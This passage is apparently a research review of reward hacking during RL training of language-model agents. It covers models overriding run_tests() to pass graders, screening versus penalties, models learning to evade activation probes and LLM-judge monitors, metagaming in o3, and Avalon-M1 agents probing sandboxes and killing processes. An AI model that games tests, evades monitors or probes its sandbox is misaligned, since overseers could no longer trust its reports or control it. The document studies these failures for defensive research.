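The most direct test is to replay the episode with a different action in place of the probe and compare the final scores. Meng and colleagues run this kind of test on agents that answer questions by searching and reading documents. They restore the tools to their state before a chosen action, run that action in one branch and an alternative in the other, and let the same frozen model finish both. The difference between the final scores estimates the action's contribution. For a neutral probe, this estimate averages zero.

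A single pair is noisy, however. If each branch independently succeeds half of the time, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.71, compared with 0.5 for the original outcome. Meng and colleagues reduce the noise by using the same random draws in both branches where possible. They also train a predictor of each action's credit and replay only some actions to correct the predictor's errors. If $d$ is the predicted credit, $D$ the measured difference and $p$ the probability of replaying the action, the estimate is $d+(D-d)/p$ for a replayed action and $d$ for the others. This is correct on average even if the predictor is wrong, but an action with a small chance of replay gets a very large correction when it is replayed.

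The alternative action must depend only on what happened before the decision. If the trainer picks the alternative based on the chosen action, the comparison can reverse the direction of training.

Replay also requires restoring the environment, which Zhang distinguishes from feeding the transcript back to a model. For mathematics, the transcript contains nearly everything. In the date-parser episode, however, if the transcript included the override but the test file were unedited, the model would continue from a situation that never occurred. A coding agent would need a snapshot of its files and running processes at each point where a replay might start.

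Estimating how much each token influenced the final answer takes less compute than replaying. Li and colleagues do this for mathematics, either by perturbing tokens or by using gradients, and move some of the advantage from tokens with little influence to those with more. A search for hidden tests that found nothing would probably get less credit after a success and a smaller penalty after a failure. A search that found them would strongly influence the solution, so it might get more credit than under GRPO.

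The methods differ widely in cost:

| Method | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| PPO's critic | No extra rollouts, but a second network, which needs 112 GB of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model |
| VinePPO | Nine continuations from each step; updates up to 2 times slower for the 7-billion model and 5 times for the 1.1-billion one |
| Shared beginnings in GRPO | None |
| GiGPO | No extra rollouts; about half a second in a six-minute update |
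| Resets | A second group of continuations, as many as there were rollouts in the first |
| Paired replay | Two continuations for each selected action; about twice the computation of outcome-only training |

The figures for VinePPO come from mathematics and would be much worse for coding agents. With the 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode mentioned earlier, nine continuations from each turn would make 576, each averaging about half an episode. Crediting one rollout would therefore take as many tokens as 288 full rollouts, or about 38 million. Paired replay of a random 5% of turns would take only about three extra rollouts, but would usually miss any particular probe.

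### Did useless actions become rarer?

GiGPO raised success on ALFWorld from 72.8% to 86.7% for the smaller model and from 77.6% to 90.8% for the larger one, but a model can solve more tasks while keeping its useless habits. Feng and colleagues' counts of repeated states are more useful evidence about those habits. Early in training, 5.6% of the distinct states in a group occurred at least 50 times, which suggests that agents were stuck in loops. This had fallen to 3.1% by update 75, and by update 140 most states occurred six to eight times in a group of eight rollouts.

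Feng and colleagues interpret this as the agent learning to avoid dead ends and invalid actions. That is plausible, but the counts come from a GiGPO run with no GRPO run for comparison. Outcome credit alone would also discourage loops that cause failures, so the counts don't show that step-level credit caused the decline. They also depend on episode length and how similar the rollouts become.

Agents can still repeat themselves often after GiGPO training. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), a GiGPO agent that succeeded on 89.1% of ALFWorld tasks had a location revisit rate of 31.5%, and 16.7% of its observations were duplicates. An agent trained with the paper's own method succeeded on 95.3% of tasks, with a revisit rate of 18.9% and 8.7% duplicate observations. Some revisits are necessary in ALFWorld, for example to put an object back, so duplicate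 observations are the better sign of wasted steps.

In *RLVMR*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report significant reductions in redundant actions on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. Their agents label their steps as planning, exploration or reflection, and a program gives extra rewards to steps that contribute to solving the task. They argue that training on final success alone often reinforces inefficient reasoning, an explanation that Liu and colleagues dispute. The result is compatible with both views, because rewarding useful steps more than redundant ones would push training toward the useful steps whether outcome credit had been reinforcing the redundant ones or leaving them alone.

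None of these measurements counts searches for a grader. A repeated visit to a kitchen cupboard differs from a search for hidden tests because the cupboard never contains the answer key, so the visit's expected benefit is zero or negative in every task. Meng and colleagues address grader probes with a separate cost rather than relying on their credit estimates to remove them. The cost applies to attempts to read the evaluator's reserved data, with a target of at most 0.01 per episode on average, and training subtracts a penalty for it from the advantage. An attempt can therefore lose credit even when replay shows that it didn't affect the score.

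## What happens when correct answers come with hack attempts?

In the date-parser episode, the override failed and the agent then fixed the bug. Several experiments with small models have measured how often a correct answer comes with an attempt to fool the grader, and how this changes during training. They show what happens to hack attempts in answers that didn't need them. But they don't test a neutral probe, because the loophole in these experiments works and an attempt raises the reward whenever the answer is wrong.

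### Answers that redefine their own tests

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems whose grader had a flaw. The prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution, but doesn't show the function or disclose the flaw. If the answer contains its own `run_tests()`, that version replaces the real one. A version that returns immediately, or only prints some values, earns full marks for any solution.

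They first ran an earlier version of the experiment in December 2025, with three random seeds per set-up. Training used GRPO for 200 steps, with 16 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. The 992 training problems were of medium or hard difficulty, and the model answered without a separate reasoning stage. An answer in the right format earned 0.5, and passing the tests earned another 3. They sorted answers into five categories:

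| Category | Passes the real tests? | Writes its own test function? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No | 3.5 |
| Correct with attempted hack | Yes | Yes, and passes it | 3.5 |
| Reward hack | No | Yes, and passes it | 3.5 |
| Attempted hack | Either | Yes, but fails it | 0.5 |
| Incorrect | No | No | 0.5 |

An answer that is correct with an attempted hack resembles the date-parser episode, because the real tests would have passed it anyway.

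Before training, the model hacked or attempted to hack in 0.09% of its answers, or about once every four steps at 256 rollouts per step. In every run with the loophole, hacks outnumbered correct answers after about 80 to 100 steps. On held-out problems, the trained models hacked in about 79% of answers, and in another 14% they both solved the problem and overrode the tests. The evaluation used different names for the test function, so the models hadn't simply memorised `run_tests()`. Models trained on the same problems without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

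About 93% of answers therefore contained a working override. At most 7% of all answers can have been correct without one, so at least two thirds of the correct answers included an unnecessary override.

Uncertainty about the solution can explain this. The model writes the whole answer in one go and never sees a test result. If it can't tell whether its solution is right, it can add an override to get the reward even if the solution is wrong. Before training, the model solved about 20% of its attempts at the training problems, so an override that always works would raise the chance of full reward from 20% to 100%. In the earlier notation, the expected push on the log-odds is $0.8\,q(1-q)$, where $q$ is now the share of answers with an override. The override doesn't raise the reward for a correct answer, but it spreads to correct answers because it raises the reward in the other 80% of cases.

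This is much stronger pressure than a probe would face if it left reward unchanged or slightly lowered it. Unlike the date-parser agent, the model also can't see an override fail partway through the task.

In some runs, plain hacks later replaced the correct answers that came with an override. Once the override works every time, right and wrong solutions earn the same 3.5, so the reward no longer favours solving the problem. The reward therefore stops protecting the model's coding ability, but that alone doesn't explain why the ability declined. Random drift or side effects of updates on other answers could have caused the decline.

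The wording of the prompt also mattered. In a single run where the prompt explained that `run_tests()` checks the solution with assertions and raises an error on failure, the trained model hacked in about 21% of answers. Confusion about the function's purpose could explain part of the gap between 21% and 79%, but one run isn't enough to tell. Confusion can't explain all the hacking, because the model still learned to override the tests when the prompt explained them.

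### Attempts that fail before they pay

Qwen3-4B almost never tried the override before training. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, that tried it often from the first step. They trained the models on LeetCode problems using GRPO and nearly the same rewards, and gave them write access to the test function without prompting them to use it.

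Most early attempts to rewrite the tests failed because the models wrote assertions that their own solutions couldn't pass. Over about ten steps, the models shifted from rewriting the tests towards solving the problems. From about step 25, they began rewriting the tests again, this time with print statements that always passed, and this behavior soon dominated training. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models.

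Wu and Tang say that the models made fewer hack attempts because the attempts kept failing to earn reward. Most honest answers to these problems failed too, so by the earlier calculation the rewrites must have earned reward even less often. That is plausible, since a correct solution can fail a badly written assertion. The rewrites were also common at the start, which would have sped up their removal.

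The models returned to hacking with the version that worked, even though their failed attempts had declined. Wu and Tang attribute this to a shortage of reward from correct solutions. To test this explanation, they replaced the hard problems with easier ones. Phi-4-mini kept solving problems and never went back to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking.

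By the end of training on the harder problems, Phi-4-mini hacked on 99.9% of test problems and Llama-3.2-3B on 78.9%. Without write access, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without the loophole. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 1.9% and 6.8%. This fits the shift in the Qwen runs from correct answers with an override to plain hacks.

The copies trained without write access are more direct evidence about neutral probes, because a rewrite could not have increased their reward during training. When Wu and Tang later gave them access, the copies hacked on 2.5% and 1.9% of problems. These low rates show that the working hack didn't develop when it wasn't rewarded. They are weaker evidence about the early failed rewrites, because a model could still attempt those often and rarely succeed.

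### Dropping hacks or penalising them

The December 2025 experiment also compared two remedies for detected hacks. Screening drops the rollout from the update, while a penalty keeps it and lowers its reward. To keep detector errors from affecting the comparison, the researchers first used a perfect detector, which ran the real tests on every answer. It flagged an answer only if the solution was wrong but passed the answer's own test function, so it never flagged a correct answer with an override.

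After training with the penalty, hacking stayed at about 0%. After training with screening, the models hacked in 0.9% of answers. That rate is low, but it surprised the researchers because none of the detected hacks had contributed to the reward-based update. Hack attempts also kept increasing during training with screening. Models trained with either remedy solved more problems than those trained without the loophole.

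The researchers' explanation was that screening removes hacks but leaves related behaviour, such as attempted hacks, which can indirectly promote successful hacks. A penalty discourages hacks, so it may also reduce the related behaviour.

The difference was larger in later runs, which lasted 400 steps and used ten seeds. Wong and colleagues report that hacks came to outnumber correct answers in four of the ten runs with perfect screening, even though the detector still caught every hack. Most of the rollouts that remained in the update contained an override, either alongside a correct solution or in a failed attempt. Wong and colleagues conclude that without a penalty, the model doesn't learn that the hack is the bad behaviour.

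### Why screening can reward the attempt

The arithmetic of GRPO suggests another explanation, though this is an inference and not one of the researchers' results. Screening removes rollouts that override the tests when their solutions are wrong and keeps them when their solutions are correct. Every remaining rollout that overrides the tests therefore has a correct solution, which makes overriding appear to be associated with success.

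Suppose 8 of the 16 rollouts in a group contain a working override, and the problem is solved in half of the rollouts with an override and half of those without one. For simplicity, a rewarded answer scores 1, any other answer scores 0, and the advantage is the score minus the group's mean.

| Rollouts | Number | Advantage with no remedy | Advantage with screening | Advantage if hacks score as failures |
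|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with override | 4 | +0.25 | +0.33 | +0.50 |
| Wrong, with override | 4 | +0.25 | Dropped | −0.50 |
| Correct, no override | 4 | +0.25 | +0.33 | +0.50 |
| Wrong, no override | 4 | −0.75 | −0.67 | −0.50 |
| **Total on overrides** | **8** | **+2.00** | **+1.33** | **0** |

With screening, 12 rollouts remain and 8 are correct, so the mean is two thirds. The four correct answers with an override each get +0.33, a total of +1.33, and no failed answers with an override remain to offset it. If the trainer scores the hacks as failures instead, the mean is one half and the total credit on overrides is zero.

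Wong and colleagues' implementation matches both calculations. They exclude screened rollouts from the group's mean and standard deviation, and set their contribution to the reward-based loss to zero. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the +1.33 to +2.83 but doesn't change the zero. Their penalty equals the reward for a correct solution, so a detected hack scores 0.5, the same as an ordinary wrong answer. A separate term that pulls the model back towards its starting behaviour still applies to screened rollouts, which should slow the growth of overrides a little.

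The effect is weaker when a solution with an override fails the model's own tests, because the detector doesn't flag the override. The failure then stays in the group and counts against overriding. If one of the four wrong answers with an override fails those tests, the total credit falls from +1.33 to +0.92, and if two do, it falls to +0.57. It reaches zero only if all four fail them.

Screening can favour overrides even when they come with worse code. Suppose two of the eight answers with an override are correct, compared with four of the eight without. Scoring hacks as failures gives the overrides a total of −1, so training discourages them. Screening gives them +0.8 because it drops the six wrong answers with an override.

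The calculation also gives a rough idea of speed. Let $p$ be the share of solutions that are correct, whether or not the answer has an override, and suppose every override works. The average push per rollout, before dividing by the standard deviation, is

$$q(1-q)(1-p)\ \text{ with no remedy,}\qquad q(1-q)(1-p)\cdot\frac{p}{1-q(1-p)}\ \text{ with screening.}$$

When overrides are rare, screening multiplies the push towards them by about $p$, the solve rate. At a solve rate of 20%, overrides should therefore take about five times as long to become common. Hacks took over after 80 to 100 steps without a remedy, so with screening they would take 400 to 500. In the later unmonitored runs, the model solved about 35% of problems by the time hacking broke out, and at that rate the estimate is about 230 to 290 steps. Four outbreaks in ten runs of 400 steps are consistent with a takeover time between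 these two estimates, as is the slow growth in the 200-step runs. The match could be a coincidence, since the estimate ignores noise and the way the optimiser rescales updates.

The selection account is compatible with the researchers' explanation but makes the stronger claim that screening would fail even if updates to one behaviour never affected another, because the surviving overrides receive positive credit themselves. Dropping every answer with an override, correct or not, would test this. Overrides would then contribute nothing to the reward-based update, so their growth should stop or at least slow sharply. Wong and colleagues did something similar in other environments, pairing screening with a more sensitive detector to catch attempts as well as hacks, but they changed other parts of the training at the same time.

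The penalty result is also limited, because it doesn't show that the same penalty would remove test overrides from a model that already wrote them in half of its answers. When a detected hack scores the same as any other wrong answer, overriding the tests no longer affects the reward. The override becomes a neutral probe, which should stay near its starting rate on average. That rate was 0.09%, so finding almost no hacks after training fits this prediction.

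### Detectors that make mistakes

A trainer who could identify every hack would usually fix the loophole rather than penalize the hacks, so Wong and colleagues also tested two realistic monitors. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and was trained on examples of deception from other settings. The other was a larger language model, Qwen3 235B, acting as a judge. When they used either monitor to apply penalties, most runs still ended in hacking.

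Simulated monitors that were wrong at random 10% or 30% of the time matched or outperformed the realistic monitors, even when they were less accurate. This is because the model can exploit patterns in a real monitor's mistakes but not random errors. The model added an explanation after the code in 5% of hacks in unmonitored runs and 29% in runs with the judge. The judge was slightly less likely to catch hacks with such an explanation. In runs with the activation-reading classifier, the model first found hacks that the classifier already missed. Later, the model's activations changed so that the classifier missed more.

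Wong and colleagues use expected rewards to explain how well the simulated monitors worked. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns 0.8 on average, because the monitor catches nine in ten hacks, which earn only 0.5, and misses the tenth, which earns 3.5. An honest attempt earns more on average, about 1.25 at a solve rate of 35%, after allowing for false alarms.

But a model doesn't have to choose between them. It can try to solve the problem and add an override in case the solution is wrong, as most of the correct answers did in the first experiment. With the same monitor, that combination earns about 1.64:

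$$0.35\times(3.5-0.3)+0.65\times0.8=1.12+0.52=1.64.$$

The 0.3 is the average reward lost to false alarms on correct answers. An honest attempt earns the same 1.12 from correct solutions but only 0.13 from wrong ones. The override therefore still earns more reward, but its advantage is about a fifth of what it would be without a monitor. Because overrides start out so rare, an advantage of that size may not make them common before training ends. In the December 2025 experiment, hacking emerged in one of three runs with a penalty and a monitor of this accuracy.

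A less accurate monitor worked better in the same experiment. It was a classifier trained on hacks from the same kind of task, and it was right only about 80% of the time during training. No run that used it as a penalty ended in hacking, and each of those runs contained at most ten attempted hacks. The researchers suggest that the classifier may have picked up early signs of hacking. If it also flagged some overrides in correct answers, the penalties would have applied to the attempt itself and given it negative credit.

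Across all the monitors in the December comparison, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. Screening hurt coding performance slightly less than penalising did, by about 2.3 percentage points at equal monitor accuracy, because penalising a legitimate answer discourages good code, while screening only wastes the answer. But when a monitor flagged too much, screening left so few rollouts that a handful of missed hacks could dominate the update.

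In the later experiments, screening with the activation-reading classifier also prevented the change in internal activations that penalties caused, although the model could still find hacks that the classifier missed from the start. Larger penalties suppressed hacking more but increased the pressure to evade the monitor. With the largest penalty, which was scaled to the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers that the monitor did not flag.

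Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. When Wong and colleagues raised the model's average starting pass rate from 20% to 49%, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in hacking fell from 100% to 60%, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. The same calculation predicts a delay, because an override helps only when the solution is wrong. When rewards are divided by their standard deviation, the push toward a rare override is proportional to $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the pass rate, so it falls from 2 to about 1.02. The delay also fits Wu and Tang's finding that hacking returned sooner when fewer correct answers contributed to training.

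Wong and colleagues tried the same ideas in a medical chat environment, where the patient's question suggests a diagnosis and the model gets half marks for agreeing with a wrong one. More sensitive monitors, easier questions and either screening or a better judge lowered hacking by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. They again count correct answers with an attempted hack, but this category includes any answer that agrees with a correct suggestion from the patient. A careful doctor would give the same answer, so the count is weak evidence of whether the model is trying to please the grader.

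### When a correct answer counts as a hack

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) counts these answers differently. It covers 325 training runs and more than 19 million rollouts, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In 305 of the runs, the model could override `run_tests()` on the same 992 problems. In the other 20, it could pass by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt.

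SimHack is a simulator built to predict when hacking will take over, defined as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It uses existing runs to estimate how a rewarded answer to one problem changes the probabilities for the others. Trained on ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the typical takeover step in eight unseen set-ups of the larger model with an average error of 11.3%. Predictions based on five real runs of each set-up had an error of 23.5%.

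The training runs also showed what affects when hacking takes over. A higher hacking rate before training didn't always mean an earlier takeover. Generating more rollouts per problem could make it happen earlier, probably because the model then finds a rare hack sooner. At a starting rate of 0.09%, a group of 64 rollouts is about four times as likely as a group of 16 to contain an attempt. Starting with the easy problems also led to earlier hacking than many other orders. This is compatible with the benefit of easier problems because ordering doesn't change how many hard problems there are. Deng and colleagues suggest that it concentrates them late in training, where correct answers are too rare to compete with the hack. Using the simulator to help choose the problem order delayed the takeover by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders.

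In the runs with an override, Deng and colleagues use the label "hack" for three kinds of answer:

- a wrong solution that passes its own tests, which earns the full reward;
- a wrong solution with a harmful test function, even if the attempt fails;
- a correct solution with a harmful test function.

A test function counts as harmful if it passes a placeholder that just returns 0, rejects the reference solution, or is strictly weaker than the hidden tests. Deng and colleagues include correct solutions because they consider such a function evidence of intent to hack. That is reasonable for a function that does nothing, but less convincing for one that checks only the examples in the problem statement. The model can't see the hidden tests, so even checks written in good faith will usually be weaker.

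Combining these cases helps to spot overrides early, before the model relies on them, but it hides whether the reward depended on the override. Suppose a model solves every problem and adds a harmful test function to half its answers. Hacking has taken over by this definition, even though every solution would have passed the real tests. A model that solves half the problems honestly and cheats on the rest would get the same hacking rate.

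The definition also hides changes during training. In the first Qwen experiment, it would have raised the final hacking rate from about 79% to as much as 93%, depending on how many of the overrides in correct answers were harmful. In some of those runs, the models went from giving correct answers with an override to giving plain hacks as they lost the ability to solve the problems. The combined rate would not have shown this change if the overrides were harmful throughout. Deng and colleagues' measure of clean accuracy is similarly ambiguous, because it can fall either when the model solves fewer problems or when it adds overrides to solutions that still work.

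Deng and colleagues stored the rollout text and plan to release the data. Anyone who reruns the real tests on those answers could separate the three cases and track how often correct solutions come with an override at each step of training.

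## Does interest in the grader fade when hacks are not rewarded?

In the experiments with test overrides, hacking got wrong answers rewarded, so training could reinforce it. To find out whether interest in the grader fades by itself, we need training in which hacks are not rewarded. The Qwen3-4B models that Wong and colleagues trained without the loophole hacked in about 0% of answers, but the model had almost never tried to hack before training. Models that already think about tests or search for graders provide better evidence.

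### Honest answers with talk of cheating

In 2025, researchers tested whether a model could learn to hack from examples that contain no hacks. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and simple programming problems whose prompts included the test cases. One test in each problem was wrong, so a correct solution would fail it. To pass every test, the model had to special-case its code by adding a branch that returned the incorrect expected answer for that one input.

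The researchers first collected solutions under a system prompt that encouraged hacking. In it, they told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. The model hacked in 28% of its answers. They sampled ten answers per problem, kept only honest ones, and used a language model and manual checks to remove any hacks they had missed. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the 146 remaining examples without the system prompt.

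On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original. Hacking fell when the researchers kept the system prompt in the training examples.

The cause is probably the reasoning before the honest answers. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32% contained a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20% contained a remark that a test was wrong. In one example, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers. The model noticed that an expected answer was wrong, considered adding a condition to work around it, and then wrote the ordinary solution. The unused workaround resembles a failed probe in a successful episode, because it contributed nothing to the answer but training still reinforced the text that contained it. Most traces were less suspicious, and the researchers considered seven in a random sample of ten innocent.

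This might look like proof that training reinforces everything in a successful episode, but supervised fine-tuning works differently from the policy gradient. It raises the probability of every example and has no failed rollouts to compare them with. Suppose a share $q$ of the model's own traces consider special-casing, and a share $d$ of the training examples do. Using the same derivatives as before, the average push on the log-odds is

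$$d(1-q)+(1-d)(-q)=d-q.$$

The model therefore moves towards whatever share the examples contain. If 32% of the examples state an intention to pass the tests, and the model states that intention in 10% of its traces without the system prompt, the push is +0.22. This gap exists because the examples came from a different prompt, and reward does not enter the calculation.

If the examples come from the model itself under the same prompt, the gap can arise only through filtering. Let $s_1$ be the chance that the researchers keep a trace that considers special-casing, $s_0$ the chance for any other trace, and $\mu$ the share they keep overall. Then

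$$d-q=\frac{q(1-q)(s_1-s_0)}{\mu},$$

which is the earlier policy-gradient result divided by $\mu$. A way of thinking that doesn't affect whether the answer is honest again gets an expected push of zero. Thinking about special-casing probably makes an honest answer less likely, so the formula predicts that filtering will make it rarer. That fits the fall in hacking when the system prompt stayed in place.

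The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest examples without the system prompt. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, both of which had hacked often before training. The same calculation could explain the difference. None of the examples ended in a hack, so training also discouraged hacking in the final answer, more strongly in models that hacked often. In a model that rarely hacks, the suspicious reasoning can outweigh this effect.

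In all of these models, training without the system prompt still left more hacking than training with it. This counts against a purely "subliminal" explanation, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. The researchers expected such transfer to fail between different base models, although it might have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini itself.

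The experiment has no run that trained on the answers alone. If hacking had risen without the reasoning traces, their talk about tests could not have been the cause. The researchers agreed that this control would be valuable. They also reported that training on honest answers without the system prompt produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. That comparison is less striking because the ordinary training kept the system prompt, so the model could learn to hack only when told to.

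A larger limitation for the question about probes is that reinforcement learning normally updates a model on text it wrote under the same prompt. The researchers thought their mechanism was almost certainly not why frontier models hack today, and they had confirmed it only in one coding task and a multiple-choice version of that task. Still, the rise in hacking suggests that reasoning about a hack can lead to actual hacks even when every training answer is honest. If reinforcement learning made such reasoning more common for some other reason, hacks could follow.

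### Coding practice with protected tests

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran a more direct test as a control experiment in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They wanted to know whether teaching a model a set of principles would stop it from learning to hack later. They trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to follow a written constitution whose rules included never gaming an evaluation. In one version, called assigned rules, the model should follow the rules because the constitution assigns them. In another, called value-grounded rules, the constitution justifies the rules by their benefit to America.

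For the control, Khursheed and colleagues trained both versions with reinforcement learning for 50 steps on SWE-smith, a collection of bug-fixing tasks. The environment restored the graded tests and their configuration before scoring each attempt, so editing the tests did not raise the score, as in the date-parser episode. They trained other copies on coding tasks they had chosen because the tasks were hackable.

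They measured hacking with ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the task description. A correct solution can't pass, so any model that passes must have hacked or special-cased its code. The prompt tells the model to stop and report the contradiction instead. The benchmark includes Impossible-SWEbench, which uses bugs in real repositories, and Impossible-LiveCodeBench, which uses contest-style problems.

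After training with protected tests, both versions hacked less on Impossible-SWEbench than before. On Impossible-LiveCodeBench, the results differed:

| Version | After training with protected tests | After training on hackable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned rules | 0.5% | 52% |
| Value-grounded rules | 6.4% | 13% |

The assigned-rules version's hack rate stayed at 0.5% after the training, while the value-grounded version's rose to 6.4%. Each version attempted 204 tasks once, so these rates correspond to one hack and 13 hacks. Khursheed and colleagues ran the control only once per version, so the rise could reflect chance differences between training runs. They did not run the control on the original gpt-oss-20b.

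The assigned-rules version became more prone to another kind of gaming. Its hack rate rose from 23% to 30% on School of Reward Hacks, a set of single-turn tasks whose prompts describe an exploitable grading method, such as scoring a thank-you note by counting phrases like "grateful". With about 1,000 prompts, random variation in the sampled answers alone is unlikely to explain the rise, though a second training run might have given a different result.

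The fall in score on Impossible-SWEbench makes sense if hacking had been replacing honest work. A model that edits the tests instead of fixing the bug fails once the original tests are restored, so training discourages this. But a model that edits the tests and then fixes the bug still passes. ImpossibleBench can't detect a change in this second habit, because its tasks have no honest solution that passes. It also counts only successful hacks, so a model could search for the tests as often as before and still get a lower score. Fifty updates would be too few to remove such a habit anyway if it barely reduced the reward.

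Protecting the tests may also have left another shortcut available. When Zarov and colleagues audited their training environments for Avalon-M1, they found that SWE-smith had added each bug as an uncommitted change, so `git diff` showed the bug and a single Git command restored the original code. If the copy of SWE-smith that Khursheed and colleagues used had the same flaw, their control still rewarded some shortcuts. That could help explain the mixed results, since an agent would gain from inspecting the repository for the answer but not from editing the tests.

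### Reasoning about graders in o3's training

The best evidence from a large training run comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, which OpenAI published in March 2026. They used tests for deceptive behaviour developed with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They define *metagaming* as reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. For example, a model might wonder whether hidden tests will detect its workaround, or whether a monitor will see that it ran some code. Such reasoning can be wrong, and it isn't a hack in itself.

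They examined part of the reasoning model o3's training in problem solving, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no alignment tasks. On difficult engineering tasks, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of task.

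The model also searched its environment more often for a grader that it assumed was there, which is grader probing in the sense used here. Yet the rate of successful reward hacks that OpenAI observed across the training environments stayed very low throughout. Interest in the grader therefore grew while hacks rarely earned reward. According to OpenAI, written metagaming also increased in more recent training runs.

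Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In one test, where the model has an incentive to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. The model also doesn't seem to have become much better at recognising tests. Its accuracy at identifying which transcripts came from evaluations did not improve significantly over this part of training. It may have become more inclined to mention tests it could already recognise.

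Another comparison makes it less likely that the model was just repeating a fixed verbal habit. In one version of a question-answering test, the researchers told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. In the other, they told it that scoring below that threshold would block it. Both versions told the model that it was being evaluated. During training, the model's talk about being evaluated increased significantly only in the first version, where it had a reason to answer badly on purpose. If it were a general habit, it should have increased in both.

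The results don't show why training favoured this reasoning. One possibility is that thinking about the grader helps a model do honest work. Suppose the date-parser agent reasons about what hidden tests might check, and this leads it to handle the fact that 1900 was not a leap year. If it reasons this way in 10% of rollouts, and doing so raises the pass rate from 40% to 44%, the expected push on the log-odds of this reasoning is $0.1\times0.9\times0.04=0.0036$. This is four times the push against the probe that slightly lowered expected reward in the earlier example. Searches for the test files could become more common along with this reasoning, even if the searches themselves achieved nothing.

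Rare hacks could also have contributed, since a very low rate still allows for some, and the figure covers only the hacks that OpenAI observed. In the earlier calculation, one group in which only the probing rollout succeeded could outweigh about 280 ordinary groups, so a few such hacks in a large run might matter more than their frequency suggests. A third possible cause is spillover from other useful behaviour, since planning for edge cases and planning for a grader may be similar inside the model.

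The researchers would need to intervene in the episodes to separate these causes. They could take a point at which the model starts to reason about the grader, sample some continuations with that reasoning and some without it, and compare how often each group ends in an honest pass, a hack or a failure. If the reasoning led to more honest passes, closing every loophole would not stop it from becoming more common. If it led only to more hacks, better graders should remove the reward for it.

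Safety training had no consistent effect on metagaming. The table compares the model at the end of the capability training that OpenAI studied with the deployed version of o3.

| Test | Samples with metagaming | Samples with misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |
| A test in which high scores block deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| A log that the model has an incentive to falsify | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

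The apparent success in the last row may only mean that the model still has such thoughts but no longer writes them down. OpenAI says it is still working on ways to tell whether the thoughts are gone or just unwritten. Any measure of interest in the grader that relies on the model's written reasoning has the same problem. Searches for a grader are easier to count because they leave commands in the transcript.

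Even when the reasoning is visible, its purpose can be unclear. A follow-up on the same o3 checkpoint, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, tries to determine whether the model pursued reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Nearly any mention of reward led the model to reason at length about what the environment was really testing, including guesses about what its designers would want the model to think they wanted. This reasoning fits almost any interpretation, so reading more transcripts may not settle the question.

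### Probes that end the session

Zarov and colleagues looked for probes in their agents' actions instead. During Avalon-M1's training, they audited 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days. Automated checks searched for commands that read the grader's files, looked past the task's starting point in the version history, or fetched code from hosting sites. They also reconstructed what the agent did in the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment, and confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it.

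Agents were observed probing the platform that ran the tasks in 25 of 147 environments. In one, a capture-the-flag exercise, 23 of 146 sessions (about 16%) contained such probes. A high rate is unsurprising there, because participants in these exercises have to break into a system to find a hidden string, and an agent can easily pick the wrong target.

In these probes, agents tried to kill or trace the program that executed their commands, kill the sandbox's main process, or move system libraries. Zarov and colleagues report that each action ended the agent's own session. They found no case in which an agent obtained credentials.

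If the trainer gave those sessions a score of zero, training should remove the behaviour quickly. Suppose 16% of rollouts contain such a probe and always fail, while half of the others pass. A group of 16 would be enough for the training signal against the probe to exceed the noise. With the step size from the earlier examples, the probing rate would halve in about 16 updates, compared with about 1,000 for a probe that lowered the pass rate by one percentage point.

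But the trainer might not have counted them as failures. Zarov and colleagues note that a trainer can retry or drop sessions that crash. A dropped session contributes nothing to the update, so a probe that crashed its session would escape the penalty, much as a detected hack does when it is screened out. They also warn of the opposite error, in which an environment wrongly returns a score of zero and training treats it as a real result. These false zeros correlate with the agent's behavior, so they bias what it learns rather than just adding noise.

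The counts also don't show whether probing was more common at the start or the end of training, only that it occurred. Some of the environments did reward hacks. Zarov and colleagues found that 60 of them returned some form of the reference answer to the model, for example in error messages or in feedback that listed the hidden tests. In 14 environments, which may overlap with those 60, an agent could recover the solution from places such as the version history.

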